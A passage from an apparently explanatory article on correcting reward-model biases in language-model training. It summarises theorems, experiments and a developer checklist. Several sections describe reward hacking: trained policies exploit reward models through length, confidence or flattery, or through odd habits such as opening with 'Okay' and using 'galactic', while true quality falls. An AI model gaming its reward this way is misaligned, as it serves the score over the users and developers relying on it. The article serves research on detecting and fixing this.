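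A program that adds only filler would change length without changing the rest of the answer. Comparing padded and unpadded answers would then be an experiment on length, so the developer wouldn't need an instrument. Neither a valid instrument nor random assignment can correct a bias that the raters themselves have.

### What a correction can do to the policy

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the corrected version. The classification depends on whether average true reward changes and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changes.

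| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper's central theorem is that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish among success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer.

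The proof uses a simple reward model whose score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, where only quality matters. The correction removes length. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, the correction changes the trained policy's average of each feature by

−(covariance of that feature with length) / τ,

with covariances taken over the starting policy's answers. The next table, adapted from the proof, applies the same correction to four starting policies with τ = 0.5.

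| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting policy. A fixed test set gives the same result in all of them, because the test answers, their scores and their true rewards are the same. In the last row, rewarding length had indirectly selected better answers, so removing that reward lowers quality.

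The classification counts a change in either direction as substitution. In the two middle rows, confidence, which the developer doesn't want, falls even though the reward model still rewards it. A correction that made answers both shorter and less flattering would count as a success with a side effect, but many developers would call it a better success. Developers should report the direction of each change as well as its size.

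The theorem also depends on the test answers differing from those of the starting policy. If the test answers come from that policy and the developer knows τ, the developer can estimate results for the trained policy by weighting each answer by exp(r/τ). This works poorly when training changes the policy a lot. For example, if scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and τ is 0.5, 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 18 answers from the trained policy.

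Testing the two trained policies avoids the problem, because the outcomes are defined by the policies' average true reward and average features. The paper proves that these averages are enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the developer needs a good measure of true reward and a list of spurious features to track.

### A length penalty in training

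The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the Skywork reward models, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated the training with four random seeds for each penalty, then tested factual knowledge with open questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how confident it was in each answer.

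| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is wide (0.29 to 0.52) but lies entirely below the interval without a penalty. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

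*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies this as harmful substitution, in which pressure moves from length to confidence. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, with 0.15 coming from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favoured confident answers more strongly in the shortened outputs. They cite earlier findings that reward models penalize hedging, which a length penalty would also discourage. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

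A length penalty could also favour flattery. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be at fault, answers endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the rate at which the policy gave up correct answers under pressure from the user did not change significantly.

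### Re-testing published corrections

A correction can also fail because the developer estimates it across prompts, while the policy chooses among answers to one prompt. Suppose answers to a simple question average 100 words and a score of 1, answers to an essay request average 500 words and a score of 5, and length has no effect on the score within each prompt. Across the two prompts, the score still rises by 1 for every 100 words, so subtracting that slope newly penalizes longer answers to the same prompt. The developer can avoid this error by subtracting each prompt's average score and length before estimating the slope.

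Huang and colleagues proposed fitting a smooth curve of score against length across prompts and subtracting it from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* compared this method with the length direction from Fein and colleagues on five reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The correlations in the table are absolute values averaged over the five models.

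| Measure | No correction | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length across AlpacaEval prompts | 0.32 | 0.04 | Not reported |
| Correlation with length within AlpacaEval prompts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with length within GSM8K prompts | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of selected GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve almost eliminated the correlation it targeted but slightly increased the correlation that affects selection. On AlpacaEval, the selected answers became better for two reward models, worse for two and no different for one, with every win rate less than two points from 50%. Removing the direction improved the selected answers for four reward models, but the answers selected by the Allen Institute's corrected model won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's choices. Three developers of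 the direction method also ran this re-test, and they used the curve method at its default strength, which may not suit every reward model.

The same paper surveys 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the re-test. Another 12 report better policies but don't measure enough other spurious features to rule out substitution. These 12 include the methods described earlier that train on borrowed answers and on causal edits. The remaining 13 don't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 meets the paper's standard for certifying success, but the standard is new and strict, so many of the corrections may still have worked.

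### Retraining on discovered exploits

Another approach is to let the policy exploit the reward model, record how it does so, and train the reward model against those exploits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on a clinical counselling policy, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. When they trained the policy on that reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

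Every five training steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's answers to find such habits and could add one new penalty. A second language model checked every answer and subtracted 0.5 for each penalized habit it found. With these penalties, the MindEval score averaged 3.84 late in training.

The researchers then added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred answer had none of the discovered habits and the rejected answer had at least one. The retrained reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, almost the same as the original's 78.48%. When they trained a policy on the retrained model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones.

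The way Baldo and colleagues built the new pairs may have contributed. They required each preferred answer to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could reinforce any bias not yet on the list. They also retrained only once, on one task, so their results don't show whether several rounds would eventually remove most exploits. Penalties that change during training avoid the wait for a new reward model, but they can only target habits the policy has already developed.

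### Judging a claimed fix

The checklist below adapts the recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* for a developer who is deciding whether to trust a correction.

1. Train policies on the original and corrected reward models from the same starting model, or have each reward model pick the best of many answers. Compare the results, not just the reward models' test accuracy.
2. Measure quality with something independent of the reward model, such as verified answers or careful raters. Include more than one kind of task, since MMLU alone would have missed the harm in the training experiment.
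3. Measure length, stated confidence, flattery, formatting and refusals in both sets of answers, and report the direction of every change.
4. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a change of scale acts like a change in the penalty τ and can look like an effect of removing the bias.
5. Check the targeted feature within prompts as well as across them.
6. If quality falls, try part of the correction. If a weaker version improves on the original, the full correction was too strong. If no version helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.
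7. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family, and estimate the correction again on data from different raters.
8. Use enough answers and random seeds to detect a harmful change. If the developer tests 20 features at the 5% level, one will appear to change by chance on average.

A policy's average confidence may stay the same even if the policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, so the developer should also compare confidence separately for right answers and for wrong answers.

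A correction that passes every item may still have shifted the policy towards a feature nobody tracked. In a creative-writing experiment by Baldo and colleagues, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. Few developers would have thought to check for that word, so people should also read a random sample of the trained policy's answers and look for habits the starting model didn't have.
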